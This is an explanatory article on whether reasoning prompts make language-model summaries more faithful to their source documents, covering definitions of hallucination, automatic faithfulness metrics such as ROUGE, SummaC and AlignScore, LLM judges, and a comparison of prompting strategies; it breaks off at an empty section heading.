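# How reasoning prompts affect the faithfulness of language-model outputs to source documents

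## What does it mean for an output to be faithful to its source, and what is a reasoning prompt?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People often use these models to report on documents. For example, a lawyer might ask for a summary of a contract, or a search tool might fetch a few web pages and have a model answer a question from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The reader wants to know what the document contains, usually without opening it. An output is *faithful* to its source, or *grounded* in it, when the source supports everything in the output.

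A *reasoning prompt* is an instruction to write out intermediate steps before giving the answer or summary. A *plain prompt* sets the same task without that instruction. Since 2022, reasoning prompts, and later models that reason without being asked, have raised scores on mathematics and logic by large margins. Whether they also keep a summary closer to its source document is a separate question, and the research on it is easy to misread because researchers use "faithfulness" to mean at least three different things.

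### Faithful to what?

Take a short invented notice:

> Turku's main library will close on Monday after engineers found a leak above the reading room. Repairs should take six weeks.

Here are four ways a model might report it.

| Output | Faithful to the notice? | True of the world? | Usual category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turku's main library will close for about six weeks because of a leak. | Yes | Yes, if the notice is right | None |
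| Turku's main library will close for six months because of a leak. | No, it contradicts the notice | No, if the notice is right | Intrinsic hallucination |
| The main library in Turku, Finland's capital, will close for about six weeks. | No, it adds something | No, the capital is Helsinki | Extrinsic hallucination |
| The main library in Turku, a city in Finland, will close for about six weeks. | No, on a strict reading | Yes | Benign hallucination |

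An output is faithful if its source document supports it and *factual* if it is true. The sentence that places Turku in Finland is factual but not faithful, because the notice never mentions Finland.

Faithfulness and factuality can also conflict directly. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of hard cases from summarisation, gives the hypothetical example of a passage which states that water has a smell. A summary that says "water is odorless" is then factual but unfaithful. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that specialists might judge differently. A model is given a passage which states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might mark this wrong because it contradicts the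 passage. Someone who works on open-domain question answering, where no document comes with the question, might mark it right.

"Hallucination" is the common name for either failure, so it does little to distinguish them. According to Liu and colleagues, the word first described translations that were detached from their source text, then widened to cover false statements in general as models improved. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) still finds no consensus definition. "Factuality" is ambiguous too. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites work that treats the source document itself as the "fact", which makes factuality and faithfulness the same thing.

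Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) write the two standards as formulas in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Let R be the reference text and c any single claim in an output.

- The output is unfaithful if, for some c, R ⊭ c (the reference does not support the claim).
- The output is factually incorrect if, for some c, R ⊨ ¬c (the reference contradicts the claim), or c is a specific claim and false.

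The two standards agree on every Turku sentence except the true addition. That one disagreement can greatly distort a measurement. The same researchers had people label 900 answers to quiz-style questions for factual correctness, 300 from each of three small models, and then had other language models judge the same answers. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged between 110 and 144 of each 300 when the prompt described faithfulness, but only 16 to 40 when it described factual correctness. Removing elaborations from the answers reduced the false alarm rate under the faithfulness prompt from 52.9% to 23.2%, so true extra detail seems to cause many of the false alarms. The size of the effect depends on the judge, though (Claude Opus 4.7 changed far less between prompts), and the references were short quiz answers, not documents. For summaries, Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right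 target.

*Process faithfulness* means that the reasoning a model writes down reflects how it reached its answer, and has nothing to do with documents. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this by cutting the written reasoning short or adding a mistake to it, then checking whether the final answer changed. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, and less than 10% of the time on some school science questions. A model could score well on this test and still misreport a contract, or it could summarise the contract perfectly while writing down reasoning that played no part in the summary.

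The word "faithfulness" can mislead because it is also used for measures that don't involve a source document. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) reports that the "faithfulness" of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.27 to 0.89 when the model answered five times instead of once. This score is how often the model's answer with reasoning differed from its answer without reasoning, on 100 school mathematics problems. The problems had no source documents, so the increase isn't evidence of better grounding.

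### The disputed category

This literature takes the division between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations largely from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* by Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020). ("Abstractive" summaries use their own words instead of copying sentences.) They had annotators read one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. An *intrinsic* hallucination misrepresents material from the document. For example, one system called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" when the article had him as a likely candidate in the London mayoral race. An *extrinsic* hallucination adds material that the document lacks. Ji and colleagues define the terms a little differently. In their definition, intrinsic output contradicts the source, and extrinsic output can be neither confirmed nor refuted from it. The Khan error could arguably be either under that definition.

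Both definitions of "extrinsic" include true additions as well as false ones. Bao and colleagues separate the two. They use *benign* hallucination for content that is clearly absent from the passage but is supported by world knowledge, common sense or logic and would be accepted by a reader, and they limit "extrinsic" to additions that are not factual. "Turku, a city in Finland" is therefore extrinsic in one scheme and benign in another, so a count of extrinsic errors is hard to interpret without knowing which scheme was used.

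In 2020, Maynez and colleagues found no consensus on whether true additions to a source should count as errors. They favored tolerating them because people who write summaries naturally draw on what they know; a good sports report, for example, shows an understanding of the game. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, support this view with an article that mentions only "Mr Juncker". The system's summary called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker, which is correct and helps anyone who has forgotten who he is.

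The objection is that readers of a summary cannot tell true additions from false ones without doing the checking the summary was meant to spare them. Early findings strengthened this objection. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. A year later, Cao and colleagues checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in summaries from a newer system, BART, and found that 15.5% were true additions and 14.8% were false ones. Judging single items differs from judging whole summaries, so these results do not show a clear trend, but readers still cannot rely on additions when about half are false. Better models may make additions more accurate, but someone reading a summary of a patient's record may need to know what is *in the record*, and a correct guess about the patient would still mislead them about that.

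Specialists in detecting hallucinations disagree here too. Most of the annotators for *FaithBench*, a mix of graduate students and machine learning engineers, were experts in that field. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.748 for the labels "consistent" and "unwanted". It fell to 0.58 when they sorted summaries into three classes, with benign cases counted as acceptable and questionable ones in a separate class. The ranking of models also depends on which categories count as hallucinations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten when only unwanted hallucinations counted, and tied for seventh when questionable and benign ones counted as well. The benchmark contains only summaries on which automatic detectors had disagreed, so its hallucination rates are far higher than those in everyday use. Liu and colleagues propose labelling every claim true, false or unknown relative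 to a stated reference, and calling only the false ones hallucinations. This makes the rule explicit, but it also accepts some claims that a strict summarisation researcher would reject, since a claim that the document leaves open can be labelled "unknown".

### How the four techniques work

*Few-shot prompting* puts solved examples in the prompt before the real task. The model's parameters don't change; the model continues the pattern it finds in the examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, established the terms. Zero-shot means an instruction and no examples, one-shot means one example, and few-shot means as many as fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. On a trivia test, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. For summarisation, each example is a whole document with its summary, which takes up far more room than a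 trivia question, so a study may use only two.

*Chain-of-thought prompting* asks a model for intermediate reasoning before the answer. In the original form, from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the prompt contains solved examples that include the steps. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the question is how many he has now. An ordinary example gives only the answer, 11, while a chain-of-thought example first works out that two cans hold six balls and that five and six make 11. After a handful of these, the model writes out steps for a new problem too, and each step becomes part of the text it conditions on next. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, more than doubled for the largest GPT and PaLM models, but on one-step problems the gain was tiny or negative.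 Replacing the steps with a row of dots did about as well as no reasoning, and so did putting the reasoning after the answer, so the benefit apparently depends on writing the steps in words before the answer. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) then showed that adding "Let's think step by step", without solved examples, is enough to improve results on many reasoning tests.

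*Self-consistency* has the model answer several times and compares the results. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) use a chain-of-thought prompt and sample many outputs with some randomness so that the reasoning varies. They then discard the reasoning and take a majority vote on the final answers. With answers a₁ to aₘ, the winner is the a that maximises Σᵢ 𝟙(aᵢ = a), the number of samples that ended in a. They expect mistakes to lead to many different answers and sound lines of reasoning to lead to the same one. With 40 samples per question, PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

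A *reasoning-tuned model*, such as o3, DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5, reasons without a special prompt. Its developers have trained it, typically by rewarding correct final answers, to produce a long reasoning trace before it responds. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, call this implicit reasoning, to distinguish it from the explicit reasoning that a prompt induces. They gave reasoning-tuned models the same brief instruction as a plain prompt, but allowed them 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of output per summary because the hidden reasoning counts toward the limit. GPT-4.1, which is not reasoning-tuned, was allowed 1,000. Many reasoning-tuned models also have a *thinking budget*, a setting for how much they reason before they answer.

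### From one right answer to many

These techniques became known for their results on problems with a single, checkable answer. Wang and colleagues state that self-consistency applies only where the answer comes from a fixed set, and that free text would need some measure of whether two outputs agree. Forty attempts at a sum may give the number 18 thirty times, but forty summaries of a news article will probably be forty different texts, many of them good. Later versions therefore select one draft or merge several instead of counting votes.

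The other techniques also suit summarization less well than they suit word problems. A word problem requires the model to derive something that the text does not state, whereas a summary requires "information compression rather than derivation," as Yuan and Zhang put it. The model has to choose what to keep from the source and restate it accurately. Yuan and Zhang describe the value of reasoning for this task as largely assumed. Reasoning does not always help even when there is one right answer. Lanham and colleagues ran eight multiple-choice tests, and accuracy fell with a chain of thought only on the test that asked for the best continuation of a passage, from 71% to 66%.

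Reasoning prompts could therefore be expected either to improve faithfulness or to harm it. The hopeful view is that reasoning makes a model check its output against the source. A model told to work in steps might list the main facts, look for each one in the passage, and notice that the repairs take six weeks, not six months. Breaking the task into steps also helped in the tennis ball example.

The other expectation is that reasoning leads the model away from the source. The model writes each reasoning step itself, then bases the summary on those steps as well as on the document. If a step brings in an association from training, the summary may repeat it. Such associations can be strong. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe asking models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many answer "walk", since short distances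 usually go with walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday questions with similar traps, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. The models had no documents to report on, so this is evidence that a learned association can override what is in the prompt, but only indirect evidence about summaries.

Both expectations could hold for the same summary. A model that reasons about the library notice might catch the false "six months" but also recall where Turku is and add Finland to the text. The summary would then have fewer contradictions but more additions, and whether the prompt improved faithfulness would depend on how the scorer treats a true addition.

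## How is faithfulness measured, and what do overlap scores miss?

To test whether a reasoning prompt makes summaries more faithful, researchers must score hundreds or thousands of them, far more than most teams can check by hand. Most experiments therefore use automatic scores. Some compare the output with a human-written reference summary of the same document, others measure how much of the output's wording comes from the source, and others estimate whether the source supports the output's claims. Only the last kind tests faithfulness, and it is the hardest to automate.

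The comparisons can disagree badly. Take an invented source and reference:

> Source: The council approved the bridge on Monday after the mayor dropped her objection.
>
> Reference: The council approved the bridge.

Suppose one system writes a false summary and another writes a true one.

| Output | Does the source support it? | ROUGE-1 F1 | Coverage | New word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council rejected the bridge. | No | 0.80 | 80% | 50% |
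| Council members backed the bridge once the mayor gave way. | Yes | 0.53 | 50% | 78% |

The false summary is closer to the reference, and also closer to the source's wording.

### Matching a reference summary

*ROUGE* is a family of scores that count what an output has in common with a reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words. For an output C and a reference R, the overlap is

O = Σ_w min(count of w in C, count of w in R)

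so a word that appears twice in both texts counts twice. Precision is the overlap divided by the length of the output, P = O / |C|. Recall is the overlap divided by the length of the reference, Q = O / |R|. The usual score combines them as F1 = 2PQ / (P + Q).

The false summary, "The council rejected the bridge", shares four of its five words with the five-word reference ("the" twice, "council" and "bridge"). Precision and recall are both 4/5, so F1 is 0.80. The true summary shares the same four words, so its recall is also 4/5, but it has ten words, which lowers its precision to 4/10 and its F1 to 0.53. The false summary loses points only for "rejected", even though that word reverses the decision, while the true summary loses points for six words, including "mayor", which appears in the source but not in the reference.

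ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Yuan and Zhang average all three. They also use BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words in context instead of the words themselves, so "backed" can partly match "approved". But BERTScore still compares the output with the reference, so it can't check anything that the reference leaves out. It may also treat "rejected" as a partial match for "approved", since opposites tend to appear in similar contexts.

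In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) compared scores of this kind with human judgments of faithfulness. The correlations dropped significantly on heavily reworded summaries, where readers most need a check. References can also contain errors, so a summary can match its reference and still be unfaithful. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) avoided XSum, a popular set of BBC articles, because almost 77% of its reference summaries contain hallucinations, a figure they take from Maynez and colleagues.

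### Counting copied words

*Coverage* is the share of an output's words that come from the source:

coverage = (words in the output that appear in the source) / (words in the output)

*Novelty* measures the opposite, usually for sequences of n words:

novelty = (n-word sequences in the output that the source lacks) / (n-word sequences in the output)

For single words, novelty is 1 minus coverage. The false bridge summary has a coverage of 4/5. Of its four word pairs, "council rejected" and "rejected the" are new, so its novelty for pairs is 2/4. The true summary takes five of its ten words from the source, and seven of its nine word pairs are new. Researchers use novelty to measure abstractiveness. Ladhak and colleagues also report *density*, the average length of the copied passages, because coverage is the same whether a summary takes all its words from the source one at a time or copies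 whole sentences.

Neither coverage nor novelty measures faithfulness. Durmus and colleagues give the example of an article about the world's oldest person, who was born on March 5, 1898 and died shortly after turning 117. One system wrote that the world's oldest person "has died on March 5, 1898". That sentence is false, but its coverage is 100% because every word in it appears in the article.

### Comparing meaning with the source

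Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, built a faithfulness score from a *natural language inference* (NLI) model. An NLI model reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Researchers had already tried giving such models a whole document as the premise and a whole summary as the hypothesis, with results barely better than guessing. NLI models learn mostly from single sentences, so Laban and colleagues compared sentences instead:

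1. Split the document into M sentences and the summary into N sentences.
2. Run every pair through the NLI model and record E_ij, the probability that document sentence i entails summary sentence j.
3. For each summary sentence, keep only the highest value, which comes from the document sentence that supports it best.
4. Average these values over the summary.

The score is (1/N) Σ_j max_i E_ij. In the paper's example, the document has four sentences and the summary has three, and nothing in the document supports the third summary sentence.

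| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The score is 0.67, the average of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. It would be 0.985 without the unsupported sentence. When the same NLI model was given both texts whole, it assigned a 0.91 probability that the document entailed the summary, and so missed the error.

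This version is SummaC-ZS (for "zero-shot"). It keeps only the maximum in each column, so a single outlier can distort the result. SummaC-Conv uses the whole column. It sorts the values into 50 bins, then turns the bins into one number per summary sentence using a small set of weights that Laban and colleagues trained on 10,000 artificial examples. It then averages those numbers.

Both versions share some limits. If a summary sentence combines facts from two places in the document, there may be no single document sentence that entails it. A true addition such as "a city in Finland" also scores badly because the document doesn't entail it. Laban and colleagues intended this, since they treat accurate background information as inconsistent when the document lacks it. Because the score is an average, one false sentence lowers it less in a long summary than in a short one.

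*AlignScore* works in a similar way but uses longer stretches of the source, so it can find support that is spread over several neighbouring sentences. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes how the method cuts the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the output into sentences. A model then scores each sentence against each chunk, and AlignScore averages the highest score for each sentence. The model was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of task, including NLI, question answering and paraphrase detection.

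AlignScore can still fail on small details. When Wang and colleagues changed "Marie Louise" to "Mari Louze" in a correct sentence about Napoleon's wife, the score fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. When they changed "2,000 ft" to "2000 ft" in a sentence about mountains, which doesn't alter the meaning, it fell from 0.98 to 0.02. They chose these examples to motivate their own improved version of the metric, so the examples don't show how common such failures are. But someone reading a contract or a medical record would want a metric to check names and numbers.

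Durmus and colleagues' question-answering metric, FEQA, hides a phrase in the summary and generates a question that the phrase answers. A second model answers the question from the source, and the score measures how well its answers match the hidden phrases. For "The council rejected the bridge", hiding "the council" might produce the question "Who rejected the bridge?" Even if "rejected" is wrong, a model that reads the source might well reply "the council", which would match. FEQA mostly hides names and noun phrases, so it can miss errors in verbs. On Laban and colleagues' collection of six human-labelled datasets, FEQA scored 58.7% on an accuracy measure where guessing gets 50%. QuestEval, which generates questions from the source as well as the summary, scored 69.4%, SummaC-ZS 72.1% and SummaC-Conv 74.4%.

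Another way to measure faithfulness is to train a classifier to decide whether a passage supports a summary. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval-augmented generation tools, did this with the *Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model* (HHEM). *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Vectara uses HHEM to rank models. Each model writes concise summaries of the same articles, with instructions to stick to the text, and its hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that HHEM flags. The articles are short, with a median of about 217 words. The open version of HHEM has only 110 million parameters, so scoring summaries from more than 130 models takes little compute.

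The most flexible option is an *LLM judge*, a large language model instructed to score another model's output. Some judges give one verdict on the whole summary, while others split it into claims and check each one. Judges need no special training and can explain their verdicts, but the wording of the instructions affects the results. They also use knowledge from outside the source document, which a test of faithfulness should ignore.

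### Why copying raises the score

Metrics that compare meaning still tend to give copied text higher scores. A sentence copied whole from the source is about the easiest case for an NLI model. Ladhak and colleagues plotted coverage against three automatic faithfulness metrics for systems that write headlines for Gigaword, a collection of news articles, and the systems that copied more scored higher on all three.

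Human raters see a similar pattern, so the metrics aren't simply wrong. Durmus and colleagues had people judge sentences from several systems, excluding exact copies. BERTSUM, the best of the systems, scored 95.0% for faithfulness after training on CNN and Daily Mail articles, where 39% of the three-word sequences in its judged sentences were new. After training on XSum, where 98% were new, it scored 60.5%. But copying doesn't fully explain the scores. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, an older system, PGC, reworded far less than BERTSUM (13% new sequences) but scored only 70.1%.

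This complicates any comparison of prompts. If a new prompt raises a faithfulness score, the model may be restating the source more accurately, or it may just be copying more of it. Someone who wants accurate extracts may not care which, but a gain from copying doesn't necessarily mean better summaries, since a copy of the entire document would be perfectly faithful without summarizing anything.

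Ladhak and colleagues control for copying by estimating how faithful a system would be if it copied as much as the system being tested but did nothing else to avoid errors. They sorted the Gigaword training examples into four groups by the coverage of their reference summaries and trained a separate BART model on each group. Human raters then judged the outputs for 200 articles, with three raters for each output.

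| Control model | Coverage | Faithful, by human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the least copied quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Trained on the most copied quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% |

These four points form a curve. A system's *effective faithfulness* is its human score minus the curve's value at the same coverage, so a system counts as an improvement only if it lies above the curve.

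BART trained on all the data had a coverage of 76.1% and a faithfulness score of 83.3%. Loss Truncation, which drops troublesome training examples to reduce errors, raised faithfulness by almost four points, to 87.2%, but it also raised coverage to 79.6%. A straight line between the two nearest control models gives a faithfulness of about 87.8% at that coverage, so Loss Truncation was slightly below what copying alone would achieve. Ladhak and colleagues' own method takes four candidate summaries and chooses the most reworded one that a trained checker accepts. Its faithfulness was 84.2% at a coverage of 64.6%, about 2.5 points above the line between control models.

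With 200 articles, gaps of one or two points could easily be due to chance, so the exact ranking of these methods is uncertain. The broader lesson is better supported, because the control models differ by more than 17 points and their training differed only in how much the reference summaries copied. Researchers testing reasoning prompts usually can't retrain the model four times, but they can at least report coverage or novelty beside each faithfulness score, as Yuan and Zhang do with abstractiveness for every prompt they test.

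Wording that adds no content can also raise a score. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) found that phrases like "the document discusses" were common in high-scoring summaries. When they submitted that phrase alone in place of a summary, it scored over 0.2 points higher than real summaries on SummaC-Conv, AlignScore and two other metrics. Adding such phrases to the end of a real summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a factual error did. In one hand-picked case, AlignScore rose from 0.33 to 0.76 after they added a sentence asserting that the summary matched the document. SummaC-Conv scores, however, did not rise when people corrected real errors.

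Few systems would begin sentences with "The article discusses" on purpose, but a prompt can make such openings more common by accident. That change alone could raise the prompt's score.

These tricks had much less effect on the LLM judge that Ramprasad and Wallace tested, GPT-4o-mini, but its scores were influenced by information from outside the source. They altered source documents to state something false, then gave the judge one summary that matched the altered document and another that was factually true but unsupported by it. The judge scored the unsupported summary higher in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the documents were accurate. Such errors were still rare, but the average gap between its scores for supported and unsupported summaries also narrowed sharply. This kind of judge may therefore be too lenient toward additions that are true but unsupported, a category that researchers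 already disagree about.

### How often detectors agree with people

Researchers usually test a metric by turning its score into a yes-or-no verdict and comparing the verdicts with human labels. Plain accuracy can mislead here. In the datasets that Laban and colleagues collected, the share of faithful summaries runs from about 6% to 91%, and on a set with 91% a detector that approved everything would be right 91% of the time. They use *balanced accuracy* instead:

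balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of faithful summaries it approves + share of unfaithful summaries it flags)

Approving everything then gets 50%, the same as guessing.

Bao and colleagues built FaithBench from hard cases, choosing articles from Vectara's leaderboard for which five popular detectors disagreed on at least seven of ten summaries. They removed noisy articles and had people label the remaining 750 summaries. The best detector had a balanced accuracy of only 62.3%. Tamber and colleagues later ran many of the same detectors on FaithBench and three other datasets, most of which were easier.

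| Detector | FaithBench, as Bao and colleagues scored it | Average over four datasets, Tamber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (large) | 52.0% | 58.3% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 52.0% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o, checking claims one by one | 62.3% | 73.0% |
| GPT-4o, judging the whole summary | 56.2% | 77.4% |
| o3-mini, judging the whole summary | 58.9% | 76.2% |

FaithBench put HHEM-2.1-Open and GPT-4o at a particular disadvantage because both were among the five detectors Bao and colleagues used to choose its cases. Still, even the best average on the wider test, 77.4%, leaves a lot of wrong verdicts. A slight difference in AlignScore between two prompts could easily come from errors in the metric.

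Bao and colleagues tried two prompts for their LLM judges, and the one with chain-of-thought instructions did worse than the simple one with all four judges. For GPT-4o, balanced accuracy fell from 56.2% to 52.2%. They suggest that hallucinations in the judges' reasoning may lead to wrong verdicts. But the two prompts came from different projects and differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Judges with built-in reasoning did better than the others, and o1-mini reached 61.2% with the simple prompt. Tamber and colleagues used adapted prompts from the same two projects and found that the better choice depended on the dataset.

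Human-annotated examples help a judge far more. Tamber and colleagues built *FaithJudge*, which shows the judge other summaries of the same article with their errors marked by people. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best judge without examples. Both figures leave out disputed cases, which partly explains why they are higher than those of Bao and colleagues. But people must first annotate several summaries of every article in the test. Additions that are true but not in the source also remain a problem. Of 84 summaries whose worst fault was this kind of "benign" hallucination, FaithJudge approved 50 and flagged 34.

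More recent judges seem to agree with people more often, at least on older test sets. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two collections of news summaries, with reasoning switched off or at its minimum. The models matched the human labels 86% to 89% of the time, but these are plain accuracies, which can be high simply because most summaries have the same label. In SummEval, the larger collection, only 18.4% of summaries contain hallucinations, so approving every summary would score 81.6%, compared with 88.7% for the best model. The best score on the smaller collection, 87.7%, is more impressive because about half of the summaries there contain hallucinations.

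Atasoy and colleagues then had two people review 141 cases where a model and a label disagreed. Where both models agreed with each other against the original label, the reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time on one collection and 87% on the other. This suggests that some of the detectors' apparent errors are really labelling errors. But the reviewers were two of the paper's authors, and they saw the models' explanations before deciding. When they couldn't agree, they settled the label by a vote in which each model's answer also counted. The review therefore probably favoured the models, and the true share of labelling errors could be much lower.

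### What human labels measure

Labelling errors are plausible even without that study. When FaithBench's annotators worked alone in the first round, their agreement was sometimes as low as zero. It became high only after they discussed their disagreements.

People may also apply a looser rule than the strict definition of faithfulness, which allows no unsupported claims. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected that annotators approve a summary when most of it is right. They had five language models judge every sentence in four collections of summaries, then combined the verdicts for each summary by taking either the minimum, which applies the strict rule, or the mean, which gives partial credit. On two collections, the mean correlated better with the human labels for all five models. For the largest model, the correlation on one of these was 0.47 with the mean and 0.39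 with the minimum. Results on the other two collections were less clear, with the mean ahead for three of the five models.

The minimum may be more sensitive to a judge's mistakes, because a single false alarm reduces it to zero. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by labelling 492 sentences by hand and found the judges accurate enough for the comparison to hold. They also looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged a sentence. In the collection with the most such sentences, 22 of 28 were in fact unfaithful.

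SummaC and AlignScore also average over sentences. In the SummaC example, the metric gives 0.67, while the strict rule would give 0.04, the score of the worst sentence. If human labels are averages too, a metric can agree with them well partly because averaging hides the same errors in both. If a reasoning prompt removed four small errors from a long summary but left a serious one, the metric score and the human ratings might both improve even though the summary would still be unfaithful.

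### A judge and two human raters

Yuan and Zhang compared an LLM judge with human raters on which way of prompting gives the most faithful summaries. The judge was G-Eval, a scoring method that uses a GPT model. Two PhD students rated summaries with the same 1-to-5 rubric, where 5 means entirely faithful and 4 means mostly faithful with small imprecisions.

| System | How it writes the summary | LLM judge | Human raters |
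|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Reasons internally, then answers | 4.96 | 4.42 |
| Self-consistency | Writes several drafts and picks one | 4.99 | 4.27 |
| Plain prompt | Writes in one pass | 4.97 | 4.22 |
| Decomposition | Summarises parts, then merges them | 4.98 | 4.22 |
| Extract-to-abstract | Picks key sentences, then summarises | 4.99 | 3.98 |

The judge scored all five systems within 0.03 points of each other, just short of a perfect score, while the human scores spread over 0.44 points. People rated GPT-5 highest and extract-to-abstract lowest, but the judge ranked GPT-5 last and extract-to-abstract tied for first. The judge's averages cover eight datasets and the human averages only three, but this doesn't explain the difference in spread, because the judge's averages on those same three datasets range only from 4.97 to 4.99.

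The human scores also have weaknesses. With two raters, the difference between 4.22 and 4.27 means little, and the ranking changes with the documents. GPT-5 led clearly on scientific papers, but the plain prompt scored higher on how-to articles, 4.60 to 4.45. The raters may also have confused faithfulness with completeness. They gave extract-to-abstract by far the lowest score for completeness, 2.77, and GPT-5 the highest, 4.48. In an example from the how-to articles, Yuan and Zhang themselves mark a missing step as an error alongside hallucinations, though leaving out a step doesn't by itself make a summary unfaithful, even when it makes the summary useless.

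The judge's scores are still the less useful of the two for comparing prompts, because almost every summary gets full marks, leaving little room for one prompt to score higher than another. If a study using such a judge finds no difference between a plain prompt and a reasoning prompt, the prompts may be equally faithful, or the judge may have missed errors in both.

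## Does asking a model to think step by step make its summaries more faithful?

Researchers began adapting chain-of-thought prompting to summaries in 2023. One early method, SumCoT, has a model list a document's important entities, dates, events and outcomes, then write the summary from those notes. Another, Chain of Density, has GPT-4 rewrite a summary several times, adding missing names and details each time without making it longer. Yuan and Zhang cite it as evidence that stepwise prompting affects the balance between how informative and how readable a summary is, which is a separate question from faithfulness. The direct evidence that stepwise prompting improves faithfulness is much weaker than some later work implies. For example, *NTS-CoT* (2026), which proposes a chain-of-thought method for building timelines from many news articles, describes such techniques as "proven to be effective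 in summarization tasks".

### Eight strategies on 800 documents

Yuan and Zhang made the widest comparison, using 100 randomly chosen documents from each of eight datasets: news articles (CNN/DM), chat conversations (SAMSum), Reddit posts, how-to articles (WikiHow), scientific papers (ArXiv), groups of related news stories (Multi-News), parts of novels (BookSum) and tables from scientific papers (SciGen). Average length ranged from about 100 tokens for chats to about 6,500 for scientific papers. GPT-4.1 summarised each document with a plain prompt and with each of eight reasoning strategies. Even the plain prompt told the model to preserve all essential facts and add nothing from outside the text.

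These are the zero-shot averages over the eight datasets, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Prompt | What the model does | ROUGE | SummaC | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Writes the summary in one pass | 19.2 | 34.1 | 72.2 |
| Chain of thought | Identifies entities, dates, events and outcomes, then summarises | 17.5 | 33.0 | 60.9 |
| Planning | Plans the style, length and topics, then follows the plan | 16.8 | 29.5 | 60.3 |
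| Decomposition | Summarises parts, then merges them | 17.4 | 30.7 | 67.3 |
| Question-answer | Writes questions, answers them from the document, then summarises | 18.7 | 32.1 | 62.1 |
| Extract-to-abstract | Picks key sentences, then summarises | 19.7 | 33.8 | 61.7 |
| Citation | Links each summary sentence to source sentences | 19.0 | 33.6 | 62.2 |
| Self-consistency | Writes three drafts and picks one | 19.9 | 31.0 | 60.0 |
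| Iterative refinement | Writes a draft, criticises it and revises it | 19.8 | 31.7 | 60.1 |

The plain prompt has the highest average on both faithfulness metrics. On AlignScore, it leads decomposition by about 5 points and everything else by 10 to 12, so reasoning seems to make summaries much less faithful.

Yuan and Zhang describe a trade-off in which prompted reasoning brings summaries closer to the human reference but makes them less faithful. Across 12 systems, they find a correlation of −0.685 between BERTScore and AlignScore (p = 0.014). But three of those systems are reasoning-tuned models, which have the lowest BERTScores and fairly high AlignScores. Recalculating from the published averages for the nine GPT-4.1 prompts alone gives a correlation of only about −0.3, which could easily be chance with nine points. Chain of thought, planning and decomposition also don't fit the trade-off,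 because all three scored below the plain prompt on ROUGE and BERTScore as well as on faithfulness.

### Errors in the published tables

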